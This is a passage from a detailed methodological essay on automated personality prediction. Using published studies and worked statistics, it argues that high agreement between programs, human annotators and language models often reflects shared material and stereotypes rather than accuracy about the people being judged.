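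Feedback could change those proportions. In Scholten and colleagues' example, a guide tells the tourist the true height after every guess. In experiments of this kind, people learn to rely on the valid cues, though they start with the most noticeable ones when they know little about the task. Annotators who rate strangers in short clips keep relying on the most noticeable cues, because nobody tells them afterwards what those strangers are really like. The model they train gets constant feedback, but only in the form of their ratings.

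### What judges have seen in common

The lens model describes one judge and one criterion. David Kenny published a general model of consensus in 1991 to explain why several judges agree with each other. In this model, consensus depends partly on how much of the person's behaviour each judge has seen, how far the judges saw the same behaviour (overlap), and whether they interpret it the same way. Kenny called overlap and shared interpretation "key but neglected". The judges may also share information unrelated to behaviour. Malloy and colleagues give the example of attractiveness, about which strangers hold common stereotypes.

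A program and its annotators are an extreme case of overlap, since they usually have exactly the same clip or text. Malloy and colleagues studied the opposite case, with 31 participants who were each rated by three relatives, three friends and three coworkers. Raters from different groups had never met or seen the participant together. Raters agreed reasonably well within each group, but the correlations between groups averaged only about 0.25, or about 0.35 after correction for unreliability. A value of 1 would have meant that the participants made the same impression in all three groups.

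The sample was small, but Malloy and colleagues cite a similar result from Funder, Kolar and Blackman. In that study, agreement was about 0.44 between judges who knew someone from the same context and about 0.25 between judges who knew the person from different contexts. Talking to each other didn't seem to explain the difference, since judges who had met agreed only slightly more (0.29) than judges who had not (0.26).

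The coworkers may still be right. If people are more punctual at work than at home, the coworkers agree because they have accurately described how the person behaves at work. Similarly, a program and its annotators may accurately describe how someone comes across on Facebook. Their agreement is misleading only when somebody takes it as evidence about the person in general.

Kenny (2021) gives standard values for a later version of the model, called PERSON, and they show how overlap can raise agreement without raising accuracy. Each judge's reading of a single act has four independent parts. Their variances are:

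- 1 for the person's real personality
- 1.5 for the judge's private opinion of the person
- 6 for what anyone would read into that particular act
- 20 for error

The first two parts stay the same from act to act, while the other two average out as a judge sees more acts. Leaving appearance aside, two judges who have each seen ten acts should agree at the following levels:

same ten acts: (1 + 0.6) / (1 + 1.5 + 0.6 + 2) = 0.31

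different acts: 1 / (1 + 1.5 + 0.6 + 2) = 0.20

Each judge's ratings correlate 0.44 with the real personality, whether or not the judges saw the same acts. Judges who saw the same acts agree more because the same chance events, such as a joke that fell flat, affect their ratings. After 100 acts, agreement would be 0.38 for judges who saw the same acts and 0.36 for those who saw different ones. Overlap therefore matters most when judges have seen very little, as with a 15-second clip. Kenny describes the effect of overlap as relatively small in the full model, which includes appearance.

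Appearance matters more for complete strangers. In the PERSON model, two strangers who have seen none of a person's behaviour agree at 0.20, entirely because of shared stereotypes. Agreement rises to 0.40 between long-standing acquaintances of the person, and by then it comes entirely from personality.

If two strangers' ratings correlate at 0.20, averaging the ratings of ten strangers raises the reliability to 0.71, by the same formula that applies to longer questionnaires. The predictions of a program that had learned only the stereotype would correlate with that average at 0.85, but with the person's real personality at 0.36, which is Kenny's estimate of how closely the stereotype matches the truth. Researchers who add annotators to reduce noise in the labels therefore also measure the stereotype more precisely.

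Stereotypes are partly true, so a stereotype can be split into a part that correlates with the trait, which belongs under T, and a remainder unrelated to the trait, which is S. With a correlation of 0.36 between stereotype and trait, the first part accounts for about 13% of the stereotype's variance and the remainder for 87%.

### Does agreement suggest accuracy?

Agreement still has some value as evidence. Bjornsdottir, Hehman and Human (2021), in *Consensus Enables Accurate Social Judgments*, combined 45 datasets with almost half a million judgements of 24 attributes, including the Big Five, political affiliation and social class. The judges had seen photographs of the people or met them briefly. Where judges agreed more, their judgements were also more accurate, measured in most cases against what the people said about themselves. In one dataset of 557 people who had met each other, differences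 between the people being judged accounted for 46% of the variance in ratings of extraversion, but only 8% for neuroticism.

Bjornsdottir and colleagues argue that people need their social judgements to be right reasonably often, so they should agree on valid cues more often than on invalid ones. They also note that many of the studies tested judgements that there was already some reason to expect would be accurate. They mention judgements of trustworthiness from faces as an exception, because people agree about who looks trustworthy but this doesn't make them right. They cite Blackman and Funder's *The Effect of Information on Consensus and Accuracy in Personality Judgment* (1998) for the point that agreement is necessary for accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. In that experiment, 360 people each watched one of six strangers on video for 5 to 30 minutes.

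The result also concerns people who form their own impressions. A program trained on annotators' ratings agrees with them because its developer trained it to, so its agreement is not independent evidence that they are right. A zero-shot model is more independent, but it learned from the writing of people who share the annotators' stereotypes, so its agreement may reflect those stereotypes. The same is true of agreement between several language models.

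### When the impression is the target

The correlation of 0.665 isn't inflated, however, if the aim is to predict the impression a person makes. The annotators' rating is then the criterion, and S is part of what the program should predict. A program that gives the polished cover letter a high score for conscientiousness is correct in that case, because a recruiter who reads the letter will probably be impressed too.

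Novikov and colleagues call predicting outside raters' judgements a valid problem, but a different one from predicting self-reports. Such predictions are useful to an applicant who wants to know how a video will come across, and to a researcher who wants to measure prejudice. The researcher needs a program that reproduces the annotators' prejudices.

The annotators have to resemble the people whose impressions matter and to have seen similar material. A recruiter who has also read the CV and talked to the applicant for an hour will rely less on the letter. In Kenny's model, appearance influences judges less as they see more of what the person does. First impressions are also less stable than later ones: Kenny puts the stability of judgements by strangers at 0.64, compared with nearly 0.75 over many months for the Big Five in general. A program that predicts what strangers think after 15 seconds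 may be little help in predicting what colleagues will think after a year.

Anyone who gives this reply also can't switch targets later. Suppose an employer finds that the program's conscientiousness scores predict which applicants received job offers. The recruiters who made the offers had read the same polished letters that the program scored. Novikov and colleagues warn that such results may come from a shared bias rather than an accurate picture of the person.

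## Studies that compare self-reports and annotators' ratings

If shared material raises agreement, a program should match annotators' ratings of people better than it matches those people's self-reports. Most datasets have only one kind of label, so few allow this comparison. In those that do, programs have usually matched the annotators much better.

### Recorded conversations

*Using Linguistic Cues for the Automatic Recognition of Personality* (Mairesse, Walker and colleagues, 2007) is an early comparison. It used recordings of 96 people who had completed the Big Five Inventory and carried a device that captured random snippets of their day. Eighteen annotators were split into three groups, and each group rated a third of the participants. They rated each person after listening to all of that person's clips, about 130.

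Mairesse and colleagues trained programs on counts of different kinds of words and on the pitch, loudness and speed of the voice. They split the participants into a high and a low half on each trait and tested the programs with cross-validation. One simple type of program, naive Bayes, gave these accuracies:

| Trait | Annotators' ratings | Self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 57% | 61% |
| Conscientiousness | 68% | 39% |
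| Extraversion | 73% | 57% |
| Agreeableness | 61% | 58% |
| Emotional stability | 74% | 50% |

None of the six algorithms predicted any self-reported trait significantly better than the baseline. When the programs predicted scores instead of which half a person fell into, the best correlations with the annotators' ratings were 0.54 for extraversion, 0.47 for emotional stability and 0.44 for conscientiousness.

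Mairesse and colleagues call these correlations relatively high, because two annotators' ratings of the same traits correlated at 0.54, 0.29 and 0.51. But the programs predicted the average of several annotators' ratings, which is easier to predict than a single annotator's. If six annotators rated each participant, one annotator's ratings would correlate with the average of the other five at about 0.68, 0.44 and 0.65. The programs therefore did about as well as an additional annotator for emotional stability, and clearly worse for the other two traits.

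The results don't show how big the gap is. With 96 people, a true correlation of 0.2 with self-reports could easily go undetected. Mairesse and colleagues also tested 2,479 student essays, which have only self-reports, and the predictions correlated with openness at 0.33 and with emotional stability at 0.24. So word counts carry some information about self-reports, though detecting it may take far more than 96 people.

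Correlations with single cues are more informative because they don't depend on how well a program was trained. People who talked more got higher extraversion ratings (0.63) and reported more extraversion (0.29). People who swore got lower conscientiousness ratings (−0.61) and reported less conscientiousness (−0.29). The annotators were right about the direction in both cases, but each cue correlated about twice as strongly with their ratings as with the self-reports. Annotators also rated people who swore as more emotionally stable (0.27), but swearing was almost unrelated to self-reported emotional stability (0.06).

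### Favourite pictures on Flickr

The clearest comparison uses PsychoFlickr, a dataset of pictures that 300 users of the photo-sharing site Flickr had marked as favourites. In *The Pictures we Like are our Image*, Segalin, Perina and colleagues report that the users filled in the BFI-10 about themselves. Twelve Italian annotators who didn't know the users looked at 200 of each user's favourites and then filled in the same ten items about that user. Every annotator rated all 300 users, and the twelve ratings for each user were averaged.

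The program measured 82 features of each picture, such as the amount of orange, the sharpness of the background and the number of faces. It predicted each user's traits after being trained on the other 299 users. The people, pictures, questionnaire and methods were the same for both kinds of label, which differed only in who had answered the questions.

Novikov and colleagues list converted correlations for this analysis and for a second one, which appears to come from *Social profiling through image understanding* (Segalin, Cheng and Cristani, 2017). The second analysis used a neural network that learned its features from the pictures.

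| Trait | First analysis, annotators | First analysis, self-reports | Second analysis, annotators | Second analysis, self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Extraversion | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Agreeableness | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Neuroticism | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

The original paper supports the figures for the first analysis. Segalin and colleagues report best correlations of 0.68 with the annotators' ratings and 0.26 with self-reports, but these are correlations of ranks (Spearman's ρ). For jointly normal scores, the ordinary correlation is slightly higher:

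r = 2 sin(πρ/6)

This turns 0.68 into 0.70 and 0.26 into 0.27, within 0.01 of the converted values. The paper shows the figures for single traits only as bars in a chart, so the second decimal in the table is uncertain. The figures for the second analysis come from classification accuracies (61% to 69% for the annotators' ratings and 54% to 55% for self-reports) and depend on the assumption of equal classes.

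Neither source of uncertainty is large enough to change the main result. With 300 people, the 95% confidence interval for extraversion in the first analysis is 0.64 to 0.75 for the annotators' ratings and 0.17 to 0.38 for self-reports. Segalin and colleagues tried seven methods and the table gives the best results, which slightly raises the figures in both columns.

The individual features show the same gap. In the first analysis, 48.5% of them correlated significantly with the annotators' ratings, compared with 8.3% for self-reports. Chance alone would produce about 5%. Annotators rated users as more extraverted if their favourite pictures contained many faces (correlation 0.53), and as less neurotic if they liked strong, pure colours (−0.55). Segalin and colleagues suggest that annotators may have given pleasant traits to people whose pictures they found attractive.

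### Are averaged ratings simply more reliable?

Random error could also explain why a program does worse on self-reports, since it lowers any correlation and self-reports contain more of it. Each self-report consists of two answers per trait from one person, while the annotators' label is an average of twelve ratings.

The formula used earlier for longer questionnaires and averaged ratings is the Spearman–Brown formula. For twelve raters with a reliability of 0.30 each, it gives a joint reliability of (12 × 0.30) / (1 + 11 × 0.30), or 0.84.

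If a program correlates with self-reports at 0.25, and those self-reports have a reliability of only 0.43 (the low estimate for openness on the BFI-10), the correlation without the error in the self-reports would be 0.25/√0.43 = 0.38. If the program were equally good at predicting the error-free part of the annotators' ratings, it would correlate with the actual ratings at 0.38 × √0.84 = 0.35. This is noticeably higher than 0.25 but still far below 0.60. For differences in reliability alone to explain the gap between 0.25 and 0.60, the self-reports would need a reliability of about 0.15.

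The same calculation works for each trait in PsychoFlickr. Segalin and colleagues report the share of variation in single ratings that the annotators had in common, which serves as the reliability of one annotator. The other columns follow from that share and the correlations in the first analysis.

| Trait | Reliability of one annotator | Reliability of twelve | Correlation with annotators, corrected for their error | Self-report reliability needed to explain the gap |
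|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Extraversion | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Agreeableness | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Neuroticism | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.09 |

A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.15 would be nearly useless, and even the ten-item BFI-10 is much more reliable than that. The averaged ratings are also less reliable than one might expect. Their reliability for openness is 0.51, about the same as that of the two-item self-report, yet the program did twice as well on the ratings.

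The program's uncorrected correlations with the annotators' ratings ranged from 0.54 for openness to 0.70 for extraversion, but after correction for unreliability all five were between 0.69 and 0.77. The program seems to have predicted openness ratings less well mainly because the annotators agreed less about openness.

Random error can also do harm a second time, because a program learns less from noisy labels. In an ordinary regression with p features and n training people, the correlation on new people is roughly

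R² / √(R² + (p/n)(1 − R²))

where R² is the share of the label's variance that the best possible weights would explain. With 82 features and 299 people, a correlation of 0.70 with the extraversion ratings implies an R² of about 0.59, or 0.71 for the error-free part of the ratings. If the features explained self-reports equally well, and those had a reliability of 0.5, R² would be about 0.36 and the correlation about 0.49. Segalin and colleagues used a more elaborate method than this, so the figure is only a guide, but the program's actual correlation was 0.28.

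The recorded conversations are an even better test, because those participants filled in the full questionnaire. The annotators' averaged ratings had a mean reliability of 0.84. If the self-reports had a reliability of 0.67, the bottom of the usual range, the difference would lower a correlation of 0.54 only to 0.48. The higher reliability of the annotators' ratings therefore probably explains only a little of the gap in these studies.

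### Job interviews

In a 2022 study of 1,073 people across three samples of mock video interviews, Hickman and colleagues trained some models to predict interviewees' self-reports and others to predict interviewers' ratings. Both kinds of model used what the interviewees said, how they sounded and how their faces moved. According to the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's *Research brief of Hickman et al.'s 2022 automated video interview personality assessments*, the researchers used nested cross-validation, which chooses a model's settings in an inner round that excludes the people the model is tested on.

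The models trained on interviewers' ratings generally had better evidence of validity. The difference was greatest for more visible traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness, according to Virginia Tech's *AI algorithms can add objectivity in assessing job applicants*. People who spoke louder and faster and smiled more scored higher on extraversion. Those who used longer words and said "OK" and "yes" less often scored higher on conscientiousness.

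In the everyday recordings, annotators rated participants who used more words of agreement as more conscientious (0.24), the opposite of the pattern in interviews. Participants' self-reported conscientiousness was unrelated to their use of these words (−0.03). Perhaps "yeah" sounds attentive in a conversation with a friend but like a failure to answer in an interview.

The conscientiousness scores from the interviews also correlated with high-school grades and with scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests. Conscientiousness can reasonably be expected to predict grades. The correlation with test scores is less reassuring, because the conscientiousness scores rise with longer words and so may partly measure vocabulary, which helps on these tests however conscientious someone is.

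Researchers later used models trained on interviewers' ratings of practice interviews to score 107 people in higher-stakes interviews. The scores were closer to the interviewers' ratings than to the applicants' self-reports, as one would expect from the training. They were also closer to the interviewers' ratings than to ratings by the applicants' references. The references had their own view of the applicant, so an inaccurate self-image can't be the only reason models and self-reports disagree.

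### Letters by Czech writers

Annotators and a language model can also both fail to match self-reports when they read the same texts. *Can ChatGPT read who you are?* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2024) used letters by 155 Czech adults and teenagers, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex and education. Each person wrote four letters of about 180 to 200 words: a job application, an invitation written from a holiday, a complaint to the authorities and an apology. Each also completed the 44-item Big Five Inventory, and someone close to them completed it about them.

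Two trained annotators, a 65-year-old woman and a 35-year-old man, rated the writer from each letter. GPT-3.5 did the same zero-shot, with four different prompts. The table gives the rank correlations between these ratings and the self-reports over all 620 letters. For GPT-3.5, it gives the result of the best prompt for each trait.

| Rater | O | C | E | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
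| First annotator | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Second annotator | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| GPT-3.5, best prompt | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The partners knew a good deal that isn't in a 200-word letter. Some letters were more useful than others. GPT-3.5's scores correlated with self-reports at 0.25 to 0.33 for conscientiousness when based on the holiday letters, and at 0.21 to 0.28 for agreeableness when based on the complaints. It makes sense that agreeableness would show in a complaint. But with five traits, four letters and four prompts, a few of the 80 correlations would be high by chance.

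Derner and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT competed well with the annotators and sometimes beat them. This is true on their error measures, but raters score better on those by staying close to the average. For agreeableness, GPT-3.5's root mean squared error was at best 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.03 for the partners. The self-reports had a mean of 2.73 and a standard deviation of 0.82, so answering "3" for everyone would have given an error of 0.87, lower than either.

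The study doesn't report how well GPT-3.5 agreed with the two annotators, so it can't show whether GPT-3.5 was closer to them than to the writers. It does show that a program's scores can be inaccurate even when it reads the same material as annotators. A current model might predict the writers' traits from the same letters better than GPT-3.5 did, but the annotators' results suggest that the letters may not contain much more information about those traits.

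### Comparisons across different datasets

The highest correlation with annotators' ratings that Novikov and colleagues accept is 0.83, for extraversion in recordings of group meetings with 85 participants. The best figure for self-reported extraversion is 0.48, from different people's social network data. The difference can't be attributed only to the use of self-reports instead of annotators' ratings, because the people and the type of data also differ, and how much someone talks in a meeting is an unusually good cue to extraversion.

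The correlation of 0.83 is also uncertain. It comes from an accuracy of 81%, and if the test covered all 85 people, the correlation's 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.65 to 0.94. The correlations for the other four traits in the same meetings were 0.12 to 0.33, no better than typical results for self-reports. It is also slightly uncertain whether the labels were annotators' ratings or self-reports. Novikov and colleagues mark this result as a prediction of annotators' ratings, but in their list of datasets they describe the meetings as having self-reports.

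Comparisons that use one program on two datasets are a little better because the method stays the same. Novikov and colleagues list two teams that tested programs both on transcripts of YouTube videos with annotators' ratings and on the student essays with self-reports. All the figures are converted from other measures.

| Team | Label | O | C | E | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and others (2018) | Annotators | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
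| Sun and others (2018) | Self-reports | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Salminen and others (2020) | Annotators | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.63 | −0.17 | −0.30 |
| Salminen and others (2020) | Self-reports | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.32 | −0.05 |

The first team's results fit the usual pattern. In the second team's results, the program did better with annotators' ratings for openness and extraversion and worse for the other three traits. The negative values probably come partly from unequal classes, so they are weak evidence about the traits. People talking to a camera and students writing down their thoughts also differ in so many ways that nobody could attribute a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 to the labels.

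### Visible traits and stereotypes

Self-reports cover more than visible behaviour, so a program may agree more with annotators than with self-reports because the program and the annotators are both right about the visible side of a trait. In that case, the gap doesn't have to involve any error.

The interview results fit this idea fairly well, since the interviewers' ratings had the greatest advantage for visible traits. But the results would also fit if interviewers merely shared more conventions about those traits, such as hearing a loud voice as extraverted. In PsychoFlickr, the gap was largest for neuroticism (0.44), which is hard to see, and almost as large for extraversion (0.42), which is usually easy to see. But the pictures may have changed what was visible. Segalin and colleagues found that the pictures' colours were strongly related to ratings of neuroticism, and an ordinary conversation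 doesn't show those colours.

Annotators may also have relied on stereotypes about sex or age. In the everyday recordings, people with higher voices got lower ratings for emotional stability (−0.45) and reported less of it (−0.25). Women usually have higher voices than men, so if the annotators thought of women as more anxious, a program could imitate their ratings just by measuring pitch. The same stereotype could also explain the odd finding that people who swore seemed calmer, if most of the swearing came from men. Mairesse and colleagues didn't test this, but they could have done so by standardising the scores within each sex, as Peters and Matz did with their Facebook users.

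Sex alone couldn't produce correlations as high as those in PsychoFlickr. The dataset has 214 men and 86 women, so predictions based on sex alone would correlate with the annotators' ratings at 0.60 only if the average ratings of men and women were about 1.7 within-sex standard deviations apart. A difference that large is very unlikely, because the annotators saw only favourite pictures and often had to guess whether they came from a man or a woman. Age is harder to rule out, because only 44 of the 300 users gave theirs.

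### How much of the gap is error

Segalin and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of PsychoFlickr in which the annotators' ratings agreed with self-reports at between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on the trait. They don't name the measure, but it is presumably a correlation. If so, the annotators predicted self-reports from the pictures better than the program did, since its best result was 0.28. This counts against Segalin and colleagues' suggestion that favourite pictures are a poor source of information about self-reported traits. The pictures must contain useful cues that the 82 features missed, and a better program might come closer to the annotators' accuracy.

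These figures also allow a rough estimate with the formula for excess agreement. This assumes the program trained on annotators' ratings would have matched self-reports at 0.28, like the one trained on self-reports. With the highest agreement between annotators and users, 0.55, and a self-report reliability of 0.5, the part due to the trait is 0.28 × 0.55 / 0.5 = 0.31. The program's agreement with the annotators on extraversion was 0.70, so the excess that the self-reports can't account for is 0.39. With the lowest agreement between annotators and users, 0.32, the excess would be 0.52.

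For these 300 people, the gap is large, and random error in the self-reports explains only a small part of it. The rest could come from a shared mistake about people who like grey pictures, or from something true that the users don't know about themselves. The gap may be smaller or larger in other groups, since the sample consisted of keen photographers.

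## Agreement between language models

Two language models that score the same posts usually agree with each other far more than either agrees with the writer's self-report. This can be because the two models, like a model and its annotators, rely on the same text and on similar associations between words and traits. The models learn similar associations because developers train them on much the same public writing. If people online treat exclamation marks as a sign of extraversion, both models probably will too.

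The earlier algebra also applies to two language models, with the second model replacing the annotators. If each model correlates at 0.35 with the trait and at 0.75 with an impression unrelated to the trait, the models correlate with each other at 0.35² + 0.75² = 0.685, and the trait contributes only 0.12 of that. Repeated runs of one model agree even more closely, because they differ only by random variation in the output.

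### Two models and two years of Facebook posts

Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italian users. About three quarters of the users were women, and about three quarters were aged 18 to 25. Each prompt contained one person's posts from one year and the number of Likes for each post. The prompts contained an average of 59 posts for the earlier year and 35 for the later one. The researchers described the traits with adjectives such as "talkative" and "reserved" and asked the models for zero-shot scores from 1 to 7. They ran every prompt ten times. At the end of the two years, the users filled in the Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI), which has two items per trait.

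| Trait | GPT-4o, single runs on the same posts | Both models combined, one year and the next | GPT-4o and Gemini, both years combined | Everything combined, and self-report | The same, corrected for the TIPI's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Extraversion | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
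| Agreeableness | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Neuroticism | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The first column of figures gives intraclass correlations for the later year. The other columns give rank correlations that control for sex and age, so differences in users' sex and age don't fully explain the agreement between the two models.

In their abstract, Marengo and colleagues report agreement of 0.58 to 0.83 between the models and 0.18 to 0.31 between the models and self-reports. Only the self-report range is corrected for error. Without the correction it is 0.13 to 0.23, which makes the gap between the two ranges wider.

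The correction is uncertain because it relies on the TIPI's internal consistency, which ranged from 0.32 for agreeableness to 0.70 for extraversion. As with the BFI-10, these values probably understate the TIPI's reliability. If the agreeableness score had a reliability of 0.60, the corrected correlation would be 0.18 instead of 0.24.

Even a questionnaire with low reliability can't explain the gap. If the models agreed about extraversion only because both measured the trait, and did so equally well, each would correlate with it at √0.83, or 0.91. Each would then correlate with a questionnaire of reliability 0.70 at 0.91 × √0.70 = 0.76. The actual correlations were 0.21 for Gemini and 0.22 for GPT-4o. By the formula for excess agreement, the trait accounts for about 0.21 × 0.22 / 0.70 = 0.07 of the 0.83. For the other traits, the result is between 0.03 and 0.09. Some of the excess may reflect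 real differences between people that the questionnaire doesn't cover.

A model's scores can be repeatable without agreeing well with self-reports. Gemini's single runs were more consistent than GPT-4o's (0.90 to 0.98, against 0.64 to 0.89), but its scores matched self-reports slightly less well. In the interview study by Zhu and colleagues, highly repeatable scores agreed poorly with self-reports.

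Marengo and colleagues also report an R² of 0.72 for openness, but they calculated it against random guesses between 1 and 7 rather than against the average self-report. By the usual definition, a correlation of 0.20 allows an R² of at most about 0.04.

### Different posts or a different model

Because the study covers two years, it also shows how much the agreement depends on shared material. These are averages over the five traits, using the mean of ten runs for each score:

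| | Same year's posts | Different years' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Different models | 0.66 | 0.40 |

Marengo and colleagues don't report the 0.40, but it can be calculated from their other figures because the correlation between two averages depends on the correlations among the scores that go into them. The calculation assumes that all the scores have about the same spread, so 0.40 is approximate.

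Switching to another year's posts lowers agreement much more than switching to another model. Marengo and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the published figures. They also interpret the agreement between models as a sign that both detect signals relevant to personality. The 0.40 suggests that something about these users lasted from one year to the next and that both models detected it. It could be the trait, or a lasting habit, such as sharing football results or political news, that both models wrongly associate with the trait. The correlation with self-reports, 0.17 on average, gives little reason to think it is mostly the trait as users see it.

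### What averaging removes

Suppose 5% of the variance in a single run's scores comes from the trait, 65% from mistaken associations that the model applies every time, and 30% from random variation between runs. Averaging ten runs divides only the random variance by ten.

| | Single run | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the trait | 5 | 5 |
| Variance from the mistaken associations | 65 | 65 |
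| Random variance | 30 | 3 |
| Reliability | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Correlation with the trait | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Correlation with the mistaken associations | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The two reliabilities match those Marengo and colleagues found for GPT-4o's conscientiousness scores, but the split between trait and mistake is invented. The average is mainly a more precise measure of the model's bias, even though its reliability is excellent by the usual standard. Averaging even a thousand runs would not raise the correlation with the trait above 0.27.

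Averaging different models can do more, because part of each model's bias is its own. If k models each correlate with the self-report at v and with each other at R, their average correlates with the self-report at

v × √[k / (1 + (k − 1)R)]

If each model correlates at 0.30 with self-reports (v) and at 0.70 with the other models (R), the average of seven models correlates at 0.35 with self-reports, and adding more models could not raise this above 0.36. In the study by Wright and colleagues, the average of seven models agreed best with self-reports, as we would expect. The improvement doesn't show that averaging removed the models' shared bias.

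The expression under the square root is the effective number of independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated it from the errors of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

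*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten models is equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. This gap may not shrink as models improve, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. It found the same for models from the same developer.

Unlike personality prediction, those tasks have agreed answers. In a closer parallel, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), 16 models rated teaching from transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings were more closely related to each other than to those of trained observers. Some of that gap may be because the observers had watched videos and the models had only text.

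Hardy and Kim also compared the models' ratings with how much each teacher's pupils had learned over the year, a measure that didn't depend on anyone's impression of the lesson. The ratings were often negatively correlated with learning, and combining models made the match worse. This can happen because, in the formula, averaging multiplies v by a number greater than 1, so a slightly negative v becomes more negative.

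### Writing a life story and reading it back

In a round-trip test, one model writes a text from a trait profile and another tries to recover the profile from the text. Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026) ran such a test in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, using questionnaire answers from 290 people. They used the six HEXACO traits, so their figures are only roughly comparable with those for the Big Five.

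Claude Opus 4.6 received each person's answers to all 60 questions, the resulting trait scores, some other test scores and a few biographical facts, and turned them into a description of about 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 then played the person described and answered a 24-part interview about that person's life. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the interview and answered the same 60 questions. The trait scores from Sonnet's answers correlated with people's own scores at 0.75 on average, from 0.68 for conscientiousness to 0.83 for extraversion. When Sonnet scored the 1,000-word description directly, the average was 0.88.

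A model can express a detailed profile in a long story, and a model from another company can read it. This is useful to anyone who wants a chatbot to play a consistent character. But the 290 people didn't write the stories, and their questionnaire answers were supplied at the start, so the 0.75 measures how much of that information remained after two rewritings.

Suppose that all language models associate conscientiousness with colour-coded calendars. GPT-4.1 would put such calendars into the stories of people with high conscientiousness scores, and Sonnet would infer high conscientiousness from them. Sonnet's estimates would then closely match the original scores, even if real conscientious people never mentioned their calendars.

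Wigler and colleagues checked whether copying or biographical clues could explain the result. They found no sentence that closely copied a questionnaire item. After they removed biographical details from the descriptions, two other models could still match a story to the right description out of five about 79% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Both explanations are therefore unlikely, but these checks do not rule out a convention like the calendars. Average recovery also varied with the model that wrote the stories, from 0.64 to 0.74 across ten models, though some of them wrote for only about half the participants.

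People can read these conventions too. In *PERSONA* (2026), three human experts and two language models rated 200 responses from a model that the researchers had steered towards particular traits. Both models' ratings correlated with the experts' average at more than 0.87. The raters were judging only what the text expressed, because there was no human writer whose personality they could get wrong.

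Wigler and colleagues had recordings of real conversations for 248 of the participants. Recovery ranged from 0.68 to 0.83 for the invented stories and from 0.05 to 0.42 for the real conversations. Length probably explains some of the drop, because the conversations lasted three minutes each and the stories ran to about 8,000 words.

Wigler and colleagues also had language models rate ten features, such as warmth and vulnerability, in both the stories and the conversations. The correlation between a person's story ratings and conversation ratings averaged 0.18 across the features. They count nine of the ten correlations as significant at a threshold of 0.005, but only five of the p-values in their appendix meet it.

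The researchers acknowledge that the test can't show how much personality is present in people's own writing, and that the figures aren't directly comparable with those from human text. They still write that 0.75 "exceeds prior benchmarks from natural text". A company that quoted this figure to sell a program for scoring job applicants would mislead its customers, since applicants don't write from a 1,000-word description of their own questionnaire answers.

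### Labels that come from a model

Labels that describe a text are easier to predict than labels that describe its writer. Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, trained models on direct evaluations of people's written answers and reached an average correlation of 0.83. Wigler and colleagues cite 0.53 as the same study's result for self-reports.

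The task becomes easier still when a model has also written the text. *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (2026) describes a program trained to score warmth and dominance using sentences by GPT-4.1, which first described each level of a trait and then wrote sentences to fit it. The researchers point out that such sentences show traits clearly, whereas real chats are full of messages like "Okay" and "No", so they tested the program on 109 more realistic messages, rated by three people with a background in psychology. A good score on more of GPT-4.1's sentences would have shown only that the program had learned GPT-4.1's idea of a warm sentence.

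High scores on model-written labels also don't show that the labels are better. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) covers habits of thought such as assuming the worst. In one comparison, classifiers trained on a language model's labels improved on their baseline by 33%, and those trained on experts' labels by 16%. The paper attributes the difference to the greater consistency of the model's labels. That may be right, but labels can be consistent because the model relies on a few obvious words, and a classifier can easily learn to do the same.

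Having people check the labels doesn't solve the problem. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 annotators, who assigned themes to quotes from community conversations. Some worked alone, and others saw a language model's suggestions. The researchers then scored the models against the majority decisions of five annotators for each of 200 quotes about the pandemic and vaccines:

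| Model | Labels used as the correct answer | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Annotators working alone | 0.47 |
| GPT-4 | Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | Annotators working alone | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 | Annotators who saw Llama's suggestions | 0.79 |
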